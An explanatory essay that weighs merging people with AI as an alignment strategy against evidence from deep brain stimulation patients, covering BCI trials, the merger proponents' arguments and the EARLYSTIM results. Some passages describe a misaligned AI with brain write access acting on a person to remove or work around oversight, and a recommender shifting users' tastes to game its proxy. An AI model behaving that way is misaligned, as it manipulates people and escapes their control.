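# Merging people with AI as an alignment strategy, judged by evidence from deep brain stimulation

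## What are deep brain stimulation, brain-computer interfaces and AI alignment?

Merging with AI is the proposal that people should link their brains to AI systems so closely that person and machine think and act as one agent. Its advocates offer it as an answer to the problem of AI alignment, hoping it would keep advanced AI on humanity's side. The proposal usually relies on brain-computer interfaces, which at present mostly record brain activity. The best evidence on what happens when a machine changes a brain's activity for years comes from deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and a few other conditions.

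### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves, or humanity, actually want or value. This is hard because designers have to give the system a definite goal, and the goal they can specify is usually a stand-in for the one they care about. Suppose the engineers at a video site want to show people videos they will enjoy. They can't measure enjoyment directly, so they train the recommendation software to maximise minutes watched. The software increases minutes watched, as it was trained to, but some of the extra minutes come from people who stay up until two in the morning watching clips that make them angry, and who regret it the next day. Neither the engineers nor the viewers wanted this result.

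The video site's software can raise its score by learning what a viewer likes, or by gradually shifting the viewer's tastes towards whatever keeps people watching. A viewer whose tastes have shifted may sincerely report being satisfied. Asking people whether they are getting what they want is therefore a poor check on a system that can change what they want, and this problem matters a good deal for brain implants.

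### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. In the usual design, electrodes pick up the electrical activity of brain cells, software matches patterns in that activity to a movement or word the person intends, and a computer carries out the command. The electrodes can sit on the scalp, inside a blood vessel, on the brain's surface or in the brain tissue itself. Electrodes closer to the brain cells generally give a more detailed signal but require riskier surgery. AI already does much of the matching. In September 2026, China's medical regulator issued a standard for the scalp recordings that developers use to train such software, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026).

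A device has read access to the brain if it records brain activity, and write access if it changes that activity, for example by passing current through an electrode so that nearby cells fire differently. The difference matters a great deal for a person's values. If software with only read access misinterprets someone and types the wrong word, the person can see the mistake and object, but a device with write access can change the brain processes that produce the objection.

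In June 2026, Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* reported that implanted BCIs are moving from small feasibility studies towards pivotal trials, the late-stage studies on which regulators base approval. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to start a trial named LINK. Neuralink calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States and says that more than 30 people have taken part in its earlier work. The implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain. Software turns the brain activity that accompanies intended movements into computer commands. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in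 Human Brain* notes that the FDA has approved a study but not the implant, which remains investigational. Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial.

Paradromics is less far along and is still running an early study of its Connexus implant. In September 2026 it announced that the implant's first user, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk with her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words. The following month the FDA let the company recruit for the study nationwide.

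Synchron threads its electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull. On 12 November it paused enrolment in the trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that joins the electrodes to the implanted electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that the FDA had not asked for the pause and that Synchron had found no safety hazard. Ten people had received the first-generation device, and one of them had used it for more than five years.

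China has gone furthest towards putting BCIs on ordinary sale. Its regulator approved the NEO system, made by Neuracle Technology, on 13 March 2026. Liu's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that on 13 July surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted one in a patient who had lost much of the use of a hand in a car accident ten years earlier. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane that covers the brain, and the decoded signals drive an external device that helps the hand move. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes the patient as the first person in the world to receive a commercially approved BCI implant.

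Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that the groups of people studied are small and sometimes overlap, that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and that no implanted design can yet be considered generally safe.

Today's commercial BCIs, including those from Neuralink, Paradromics, Synchron and Neuracle, mainly read from the brain. One exception is an implant from the German company CorTec, which delivered stimulation to help a stroke patient recover and also let the patient control a computer. CorTec's chief executive told Alexander that, as far as the company knew, no one had documented such a case before. Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, writes to the brain and has been part of routine medicine since the 1990s.

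### How deep brain stimulation works

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a target deep in the brain. The surgeon uses brain scans to plan a route, drills a small hole in the skull and lowers a thin lead until the metal contacts near its tip are in the target. Most people who have DBS for Parkinson's disease receive one lead on each side of the brain. The surgeon also implants a pulse generator, a battery-powered unit much like a heart pacemaker, under the skin, usually below the collarbone. A wire running up the neck connects it to the leads. The main surgical risks are infection, bleeding and broken hardware.

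The effect of stimulation depends on its site, strength, frequency and pulse width. A common starting point in Parkinson's disease is about 130 pulses a second, each lasting about 60 millionths of a second, with a strength between 1 and 4 milliamps. The clinician adjusts the site after surgery by choosing which contacts carry the current. A stronger current intensifies the effect but also spreads further, and can reach neighbouring tissue with different functions.

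Clinicians find good settings largely by trial. Typically, a few weeks after the operation, the clinician switches on one contact at a time and raises the current in small steps. Stiffness or tremor eases at one level, and side effects such as slurred speech, tingling or a pulling muscle begin at a higher one. A contact with a wide gap between those two levels is a good candidate. Adjustment continues over the following months, often while the neurologist lowers the patient's drug dose. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as complex and iterative, and says that results depend strongly on it. The method suits tremor and stiffness, which often respond within minutes, better than mood and motivation, which can shift after the patient has gone home.

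Researchers only partly understand why DBS works. Surgeons used to relieve the same symptoms by destroying small areas of tissue, and the older theory was that stimulation has a similar effect by silencing overactive cells without destroying them. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a move away from this "functional lesion" model towards the view that the pulses break up abnormal rhythms and let signals pass more normally around whole circuits linking the cortex with deeper structures. Some effects are immediate, but others come from slower changes in the connections between cells. These changes complicate the common description of DBS as reversible, because they may not vanish as soon as a clinician turns off the current. Turning it off also does not repair the small injuries caused by inserting the lead.

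The evidence for the rhythm theory is good but limited. In untreated Parkinson's disease, cells in the target area show exaggerated "beta" activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second, and the symptoms ease when treatment suppresses it. Yet Koeglsperger and colleagues estimate that beta activity explains only 17 to 20 percent of the difference in motor severity between patients.

Effects on thinking and mood are even harder to predict from anatomy. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Michael Fox's team on two groups of Parkinson's patients (33 and 28 people) and one group of 46 people with Alzheimer's disease. Stimulation at sites connected to the same memory circuit was associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and with improvement in those over 65, whichever disease they had. Similarly,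 in preliminary results for depression, stimulating sites connected to the depression circuit was associated with improvement in people who were severely depressed beforehand and with new depression in people who were not. If these findings hold up, the stimulation site alone is not enough to predict how a device will affect a particular person.

### Who receives it

The table lists the main uses. Essential tremor is shaking that occurs mostly during movement, and dystonia is a disorder in which muscles contract and twist the body out of position. The humanitarian exemption is a US route to market for devices that serve small numbers of patients. The maker must show probable benefit, which is a lower standard than proof of effectiveness.

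| Condition | Usual targets | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Essential tremor | Part of the thalamus | Approved 1997 |
| Parkinson's disease | Subthalamic nucleus or globus pallidus internus | Approved 2002 |
| Dystonia | Globus pallidus internus, sometimes the subthalamic nucleus | Humanitarian exemption, 2003 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Internal capsule and nearby ventral striatum | Humanitarian exemption |
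| Treatment-resistant depression | Subcallosal cingulate, nucleus accumbens or medial forebrain bundle | Experimental |

Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric condition on the American list. For depression, Sremic and colleagues report that some studies found promising results at several targets, while others found no reduction in symptoms. Researchers are also trying DBS for anorexia nervosa, addiction and Alzheimer's disease, mostly in small early studies.

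Fleeting and colleagues estimate that at least 300,000 DBS devices have been implanted so far. The number of people may well be lower, because some patients have two generators and many need a replacement when the battery runs down. Even so, several orders of magnitude more people have received DBS devices than implanted BCIs.

### Constant and adaptive stimulation

In conventional DBS, the generator delivers the same pulses day and night, whatever the patient is doing, until somebody changes the settings. Adaptive stimulation, also called closed-loop stimulation, adjusts itself in response to recorded brain signals, so the device has read access to the brain as well as write access. Hannon (2026), in *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson’s*, compares it to a pacemaker and traces some 20 years of work behind it.

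Most adaptive systems for Parkinson's disease follow beta activity, which they record through the implanted leads. A single-threshold device raises stimulation when beta activity crosses a preset level, fast enough to interrupt bursts lasting more than about half a second. A dual-threshold device adjusts the current over minutes to keep beta activity between an upper and a lower limit, so it follows the slow rise and fall of the patient's medication levels.

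Beta activity is a proxy for what the patient wants, much as minutes watched were a proxy for enjoyment. Some patients show little beta activity, it tracks tremor poorly, and electrical noise from the heartbeat or movement can trigger the device by mistake. The links between beta activity and mood are weak and inconsistent, and adaptive control of mood is still exploratory.

The largest test so far, the ADAPT-PD trial, enrolled 68 people already living with constant DBS. The main measure was "on" time, the hours in a day when treatment controls symptoms without troublesome involuntary movements. Dual-threshold stimulation added about 1.4 hours on average, but results varied widely, with 22 people doing better than on constant stimulation and 13 doing worse. Starting DBS often adds three to five hours. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation. About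 45 percent of participants preferred it even though it gave them less good "on" time than constant stimulation. They may have felt a benefit that the diaries did not record, such as steadier days, but the trial does not show whether that is the reason. Koeglsperger and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established a clear advantage for adaptive over constant stimulation, though selected patients seem to benefit.

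Regulators have nonetheless approved adaptive stimulation for ordinary care. Medtronic (2025) announced European approval of its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in January 2025, and American approval followed in February. The American announcement called the product the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever (Medtronic, 2025), which is reasonable if a BCI is any device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. A second company, Newronika, obtained European certification for its adaptive system in July 2026 (Newronika, 2026).

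### Why these patients matter for merger

People with DBS live for years with a device that changes brain activity involved in mood, motivation and choice, often without anyone intending to change those things. The subthalamic nucleus, the most common target in Parkinson's disease, is only a few millimetres across, and its movement area lies close to areas connected with emotion and thought, so current meant for one can reach the others. Sremic and colleagues list apathy, irritability and hypomania (an unusually elevated and driven mood) among the reported effects, along with relief from depression and anxiety. They argue that emotional effects are often part of how the treatment works, not a separate side effect. A merger that gave an AI system write access to the brain would act on some of the same circuits, and its supporters assume that the person would still act on their own values.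 The experience of DBS patients and their families bears on that assumption, although the illness and the drugs also affect mood and choice, and researchers often struggle to separate the causes.

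## How is merging with AI supposed to make AI safe?

Most people who propose merging with AI expect and fear that AI systems will become so capable that human wishes no longer affect what happens. They hope that a close enough link with AI would let people keep influencing events. They differ on what the link would be, and several have said little about why it would make AI safe.

### The proposals

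The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so he would rather have a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity will be the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) for digital intelligence and will fade away. He left the means open, mentioning both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. The friendship would not count as a merger in the sense used here, because the person and the chatbot would remain separate agents.

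Altman also thought the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted finding the algorithms very hard to resist and said he had been addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. His example of an early merger does little to recommend the idea, because the software changed what he wanted in a way he disliked.

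Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company's first funding was $252 million, from OpenAI and others. Its scientists want to detect the activity of brain cells with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than today's electrodes, and to make the signal clearer by adding proteins to the cells. They have not explained how they would deliver the proteins, though gene therapy is the likely route. Ultrasound might also change brain activity, so the plan could extend to write access.

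The company's public case has little to do with alignment. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that people will need such a device to be more creative and understand more once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI wrote about a more natural way to use AI. Both are reasons to want the product, but neither implies that it would make AI safer.

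Elon Musk's argument is mostly about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries each second. He said in 2024 that Neuralink's long-term goal is to improve the symbiosis between people and AI by letting people communicate much more (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a*). On a podcast that year, quoted on the fan site muskwiki, he estimated that a person puts out less than one bit of information a second, averaged over a day. He said an AI that communicates at terabits a second would find this "like talking to a tree". He thought people could still supply a superintelligent AI with will, even if they had no useful abilities to offer it. By muskwiki's paraphrase, he says the plan may help with AI safety but is not a panacea.

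Musk described the result more fully to the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote an essay on Neuralink in 2017. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 collection of the arguments on both sides by the pseudonymous writer niplav, quotes the essay. Musk imagined AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind, on top of the cortex and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and basic drives. Hungry people say "I'm hungry" and don't attribute the hunger to their limbic system. Urban explained that, in the same way, a merged person who got an answer from the AI would feel that they had thought of it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

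Musk has lately sounded more resigned. In The Economist's July interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to be in control in ten, just as chimpanzees don't control people. His prediction may still leave room for merger. A commenter on *In a new interview, Elon Musk clearly says he expects AIs can’t*, a forum post about similar remarks, suspects that Musk would count a person who had replaced all their biological parts as an AI.

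Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" that only a very powerful world government could stop every small group with computers from building a superintelligent AI. He fears such a government too, and expects that somebody will therefore build the AI. He thinks people using screens and keyboards will be too slow to hold their own against it, but a brain-computer interface could cut the time each exchange with a machine takes from seconds to milliseconds. FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023) reports his conclusion that people would then keep some "meaningful agency" over the world. His later steps include biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer.

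The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has the most detailed plan. He calls it bci/acc, for accelerating brain-computer interfaces, and explained it in early 2024 on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*). He expected superintelligent AI in three to ten years and thought it might give human rights as little weight as people give the rights of ants. He first considered several other responses. He argued that a slowdown would fail if a single developer defected, and that locking the AI in a secure computer would fail because someone would talk a guard into opening it. He saw accepting AI as humanity's successor as possible, but he would like people to stay around. He prefers spreading powerful AI widely so that many systems keep one another in check, and he regards bci/acc as a branch of that idea.

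In McConaghy's plan, a person's brain works with a silicon co-processor over a very fast connection. Computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades, and he expects a brain joined to it to share in the improvement. The connection must be fast for safety as well as performance, because he wants each brain to give its co-processor feedback continuously and in real time, so that the co-processor keeps to the brain's goals. AI companies already do something similar when they adjust their models using people's ratings of the models' answers.

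### What would merging consist of?

niplav passes on a useful division by the philosopher Robert Long, who sorted the possible benefits of BCIs for AI risk into enhancement, merge and alignment aid.

With enhancement, people become smarter and stay in charge of their tools. An implant might let someone hold eleven items in working memory instead of about seven, or send a colleague a complicated mental model without having to explain it. Enhanced people might then work out how to align AI, or become capable enough that nobody needs superintelligent machines. But the researchers who make AI more powerful can buy the same implants. Unless the devices increase wisdom along with intelligence, niplav expects the gains in alignment and in AI power to roughly cancel out.

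Alignment aid uses the brain as a source of data. When a person marks one of two AI answers as better, the click carries very little information. Brain recordings might show that the person found the answer funny, slightly repellent and not quite believable at once, and developers could train the model on this more detailed feedback. Recordings might also help narrow down which values lie behind a person's behaviour. This only requires reading brain activity, and sensors outside the skull might be enough.

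Someone would still have to establish which pattern in the recordings means approval, probably by comparing the patterns with what people say they feel, and any mistakes in those reports would carry over into the interpretation. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps ultimate values separate from habits and from the means to other ends. And if developers reward an AI for producing the approval pattern, it can succeed by changing the viewer, much like the video site's software. These are serious but ordinary research problems. Alignment aid doesn't require anyone to become one agent with a machine, so it could work even if merger turns out to be a bad idea.

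The contents of the merge category are much less clear. niplav looked for an explanation of how merging would work, found none, and tried to construct some. In one version, the AI presents possible outcomes, the person's brain signals how desirable each is, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best ones. In another, a person with an implant does the long-term planning, since that might be where an AI is most likely to go wrong, and the AI handles the short-term steps. In a third, the person overrides the AI's choice of action whenever they disagree with it.

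*Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes a more literal design. Electrodes would connect a person's brain to an artificial neural network, which would be trained to predict the brain's activity and write its predictions back. A network that predicts well would behave like extra brain tissue, and over time more of the person's thinking could take place in it. The paper calls the idea highly speculative and notes that its authors are not neuroscientists. Still, the proposal partly answers the complaint that merging is underspecified, because it says what the machine learns and what it does to the brain.

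### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out a full argument from brain links to safe AI. Put together, their proposals seem to need five premises:

1. AI will outstrip people who have no link to it.
2. A link lets people keep a real part in decisions.
3. The combined agent keeps the person's values.
4. Merged individuals will act well toward everyone else.
5. The link arrives in time, and can compete with AI that has no human in it.

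The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. They aren't independent, though, and some of the advocates' best replies on one premise make another harder to defend.

### Will AI outstrip unaided people?

This is the safest of the five. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2024 Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that progress over the previous year had felt slower than the leap before it, but that impression is now out of date.

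Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to the advocates' conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather correct that mistake by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. In his view, advocates of merger treat dangerous AI as inevitable, even though companies are choosing to build it.

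Advocates of merger answer that nobody can stop AI progress. Altman thought that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. The pro-merger essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that firm limits on AI would require governments to police software by force anywhere in the world or put every data centre under a global authority. These are decent arguments against expecting a permanent ban, but they are weaker against Russell, who wants a different kind of AI and doesn't need progress to stop. Developers of a more deferential machine might still lose out to competitors if deference makes it slower or less useful. But merger has no obvious advantage there, because a person in the loop is also likely to slow a machine down.

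### Does a faster link keep people in the decisions?

Musk's figure of less than one bit a second is an average over the whole day, including sleep and silence. Ordinary speech carries tens of bits a second. So people usually leave most of their existing bandwidth unused, which suggests that bandwidth is not what limits them. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post in favour of enhancement, similarly argued that the bottleneck seems to be the speed of human thought, and that a truly helpful AI will understand speech very well.

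The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised this doubt in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and the slow part is making sense of them. Brains also don't store knowledge in a common format, so one can't simply copy a file into someone's memory. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risk of infection, bleeding or mental decline. His evidence on mental decline included a study of Parkinson's patients with deep brain stimulation. But his chapter is about whether implants are a likely route to superintelligence, and niplav rightly notes that this leaves open whether they could help with alignment.

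Even if people think slowly, a person who can see what an AI is about to do and veto it within a fraction of a second has more control than one who reads a report the next day. McConaghy's continuous feedback relies on this, and niplav grants that someone with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch a bad plan early. But a quick veto only helps if the person understands the plan, so it helps a lot when a robot arm is moving towards a cup and little when the AI is proposing a corporate merger in forty countries.

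niplav's main objection is that most accounts of merging just describe faster interaction. Anything a person could do through an implant, such as rating an answer or inspecting a model, they could also do with a keyboard. If no way of supervising AI through a keyboard makes it safe, doing the same thing faster won't help much.

The devices in use so far fit this description. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, Vance presents Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, as a forerunner of people who have AI fused into their brains. Arbaugh uses the implant to move a cursor. In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink showed a participant in a trial for people who have lost their speech calling up the AI agent Grok by thought and giving it a task (Губайловский, *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*). This is wonderful for someone who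 can't speak or type, but it is the same thing other people do with a phone.

If an AI's goals differ from a person's and it tries to achieve them as fully as possible, it has a reason to remove or work around a person who can interfere with its plans. Write access would let it act directly on the person's brain, which it can't do through a keyboard. niplav points out that people have had long practice at resisting manipulative talk, but the brain has no comparable defence against hostile signals at the level of its cells. With read access only, the AI couldn't act on the brain in this way, although it could still manipulate the person through what it shows them.

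If the AI is already aligned, people don't need to merge with it to be safe, and if it isn't, connecting it to a brain looks reckless. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* advised against letting an untrusted AI both read and change what goes on in people's heads.

Musk's comparison with the limbic system is one answer. People are single agents even though parts of their brains pull in different directions. niplav replies that an advanced AI, unlike the limbic system, might be a cleverer planner than the cortex, with long-term aims of its own. The network that learns to predict brain activity is a better answer. Its only aims would be those it picked up from the brain, so there would be no second agent to distrust. niplav allows for something like this, since the argument about removing the person applies to AI systems that maximise a goal and may not apply to others. If this design works,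 the person does remain part of the decisions. But the network would also write its predictions into the brain all day, and every wrong prediction would push the person slightly towards what the network had predicted.

### Would merged people treat everyone else well?

Altman wanted one team in which everyone cares about everyone else. Linking one person to one AI doesn't create such a team. If the link works perfectly, it makes that person much more powerful without changing who they like or resent.

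According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk wants Neuralink to bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that no single group has a monopoly on it. McConaghy also insists that at least millions of people must have the link, so that nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate. He compares the result to a constitution that divides power between branches of government, or to a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain together.

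This depends on nobody getting far ahead, and Buterin has explained how somebody might. Suppose one group starts out twice as powerful as another. If both double their power every year, the first is still twice as powerful after five years. But if its lead also helps it improve faster, so that it doubles every nine months while the other still takes twelve, it is about six times as powerful by then. In the worst case Buterin considers, one group makes a sudden discovery, uses it to make all the other discoveries first, and takes over everything.

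There would probably be few users at first. Core Memory estimates that a dose of gene therapy for one adult brain would currently cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if a therapy that spread widely enough existed. niplav worries that people with greatly increased intelligence might become "drunk with power" or be unable to cope with what they learn. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good judgement about how to use it. niplav gives the example of today's AI researchers, who are very intelligent but, if the warnings about AI are right, are doing something they would reject on reflection.

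Another worry is that BCIs could help a totalitarian state last indefinitely, as a writer called Jack argued in a 2020 essay that niplav cites. Such a state normally has to guess who is disloyal, because people can keep their opinions to themselves. With read access to its citizens' brains it could guess much better, and with write access it might make them content. Distributing the devices widely wouldn't protect against this and could make it worse, since the state needs them in as many heads as possible.

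Brain recordings might also build trust between rivals. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to check that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty. This would be valuable if it worked, and it needs only read access. But both leaders would have to let a foreign power record their brains, and nobody has a reliable lie detector.

Buterin prefers many centres of power to one world government. That is a sound reason to want BCIs, if they come, to be widespread and controlled by their users, but it isn't evidence that they would be. The premise as a whole looks doubtful, though perhaps no more so than the same hope about any other powerful technology.

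### Can a merged person keep up?

The dates don't fit together well. McConaghy's range of three to ten years, counted from early 2024, runs from 2027 to 2034, and Musk's five years end in 2031. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that Neuralink hopes to put its device in one healthy volunteer by 2030, but McConaghy's plan needs millions of users. Blania expects Merge Labs' work to take many years and says that a lot of scientific risk remains.

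To save time, McConaghy would start with devices that need no surgery. A company would sell a headset or glasses for sending silent messages, and users would then ask for faster connections until some were willing to have implants. His host, Jim Rutt, doubted that anyone would wear a large device on their face to send slow text messages, and thought such a product would have to be about five times better than a phone. McConaghy agreed that it needs a large advantage and said he didn't know which use would provide it. Investors and inventors keep trying, and in September 2026 the futurist Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, which is developing an interface based on nanoparticles that users would inhale through the nose, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Whether any of these methods can carry enough information is a separate question.

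niplav also objects that even a good link would give people only a fixed gain, while AI keeps improving. If a link makes someone ten times as capable, and AI capability doubles every *T* months, AI makes up the difference in *T* × log₂(10) months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 3.6 × 3.32, or about 12 months. A hundredfold gain would last about two years, and a twofold gain 3.6 months. These figures are only illustrative, because METR measured the length of tasks, not capability in general.

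The problem remains even though, as an advocate could fairly point out, the AI part of a merged person improves as fast as any other AI. Suppose a project needs ten hours of work by an AI, plus some decisions. Assume for simplicity that the decisions would at first take either a person or an AI one hour. AI then becomes ten times faster every year, while people stay the same. The table gives the total time in minutes.

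| | AI alone | AI and an unaided person | AI and a person whose link makes them decide ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 660 | 660 | 606 |
| After 1 year | 66 | 120 | 66 |
| After 2 years | 6.6 | 66 | 12 |
| After 3 years | 0.7 | 61 | 6.6 |

By the third year, both mixed teams spend nearly all their time waiting for the person. The link only delays this by a year. The human improves the team while AI is the weaker partner, but becomes the bottleneck once AI is good enough at every part of the job. Companies and armies that leave the person out will then finish first. Beren (2023), in *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution, arguing that AI systems that copy and modify themselves will compete for computing power, and that people use too much energy and reproduce too slowly to keep up.

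In one possible reply for advocates, Hyperdimensional suggests that people have a lot of tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to write it down, and that an AI might need a close link to people to get at it. A mixed team could then do better than an AI alone, and speed would matter less. This could well be true for some kinds of work and for some time. But tacit knowledge gives people a lasting place only if AI can't learn the same things from recordings or its own experience.

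Governments could also forbid AI that has no human in it. But McConaghy's reason for dismissing a slowdown, that one defector would ruin it, applies to this ban too. If countries could enforce the ban, they could probably also enforce a slowdown, and would then have much less need of implants.

The most natural reply is that the person needn't make every decision. Musk suggests something similar when he describes people as a source of will, who say what they want and let the AI work out the rest. In the example, a person who spends one minute on the project and leaves the other 59 minutes of decisions to the AI no longer slows it down much. Many people run companies this way and stay in charge, but they can check on their staff and replace those who ignore their wishes. This is harder when the staff are a thousand times faster and cleverer than their employer. Leaving more decisions to the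 AI makes the team more competitive, but it also makes the arrangement less of a merger in which people keep a real part.

### The premise about values

One way to keep both speed and a real part in decisions is to let the link do some of the deciding for the person. It could predict what they would choose and act on the prediction, or stimulate the brain so that they choose faster. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical AI with enough brain data to express a user's desires better than the user can. If the predictions are accurate and the stimulation doesn't change what the person cares about, the result is still the person's own will, at machine speed. Much of the argument therefore depends on value preservation, the condition that a person after merging still acts on values they held, or would accept, before it.

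The condition is also hard for the merged person to check. Suppose a woman who has always put her children before her career gets a link that is good at her job. After a year she works most evenings and sincerely says that she wants to. The link may have helped her see that she had always wanted this, or it may have strengthened the motives it could most easily satisfy. In Urban's description of a successful merger, the AI's contributions feel like the person's own thoughts, so both cases might feel the same to her.

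Evidence from brain stimulation can help with the question of value preservation, because researchers have asked patients and their families what happened to the patients' moods, wishes and choices. It can't settle how fast AI will improve, whether implants will arrive in time, or how newly powerful people will treat their neighbours. The stimulators are far simpler than an AI and have no goals that compete with the patient's. If patients' values shift even so, merging with a device that can learn and plan has a serious problem, and if they stay the same, advocates can claim some initial support. This matters because a link that met all the other conditions but didn't preserve values would produce fast, capable agents acting on values that nobody had chosen.

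## Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Personality means a person's relatively stable patterns of feeling, thinking, wanting and behaving. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) divides it into broad traits such as extraversion, more specific characteristics such as goals and values, and the life story that gives a person a sense of who they are. Merging with an AI could make someone more talkative without changing their values, or the reverse. Goals and values matter most for alignment, but researchers have mostly measured traits and psychiatric symptoms.

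Changes in a patient's illness or medication can be mistaken for effects of the stimulation on personality. So can recovery, since people who have been ill for years may be able to go to parties again. A study without a comparison group can't separate these causes.

### Randomised trials

The best evidence comes from EARLYSTIM, a trial at 17 centres in France and Germany. It enrolled 251 people with Parkinson's disease who were aged 60 or younger and had had complications such as involuntary movements for no more than three years. The trial randomly assigned 124 of them to stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus plus medication, and 127 to medication alone. *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommée, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) compares the two groups' behaviour over two years.

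Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation, and Parkinson's drugs make up for the loss. Patients can develop "hyperdopaminergic" behaviour, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, if the dopamine effect is too strong, and apathy, depression and anxiety if it is too weak. Lhommée and colleagues used a scale that scores the two kinds of problem separately.

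| Over two years | Stimulation plus medication | Medication alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drug dose | Down 39% | Up 21% |
| Hyperdopaminergic behaviour (0 to 56) | Down 1.26 points | Up 1.12 points |
| Swings in mood and mental state (0 to 8) | Down 0.65 points | Down 0.02 points |
| Patients who stopped antidepressants | 12 | 4 |
| Patients who started antipsychotics | 1 | 9 |
| Suicides | 2 | 1 |

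Changes in apathy and depression did not differ between the groups, but people with stimulators ended up with fewer behavioural problems on average than people without them. The average difference in hyperdopaminergic behaviour was modest, at 2.4 points on a 56-point scale, but a few people could have lost a serious gambling problem and a few others gained one without changing the average much. There were too few suicides to compare the groups.

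EARLYSTIM compared two whole treatments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stimulation itself. By the end, the stimulated patients were taking much less dopamine medication, which could explain most of their advantage. A healthy person who merged with an AI wouldn't be taking these drugs, so they couldn't benefit from reducing them.

The patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and Medtronic, which makes stimulators, helped fund the trial. The patients were young for people with Parkinson's disease, averaging about 53, and *Update on deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* cautions that the results may not apply to people in their sixties and seventies.

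The scale measures problems, so it would miss many changes in personality. For example, a woman who lost interest in her church and took up sailing would score the same as before. Wilt and colleagues found only one randomised trial that had used a questionnaire about normal personality, by Boel and colleagues (2016). Conscientiousness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions) did not change, while the results for extraversion, agreeableness and openness were between no change and a decline. But Boel's team randomised patients between two stimulation targets, so every patient received stimulation and the trial can't show how they would have changed without it.

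### Personality questionnaires

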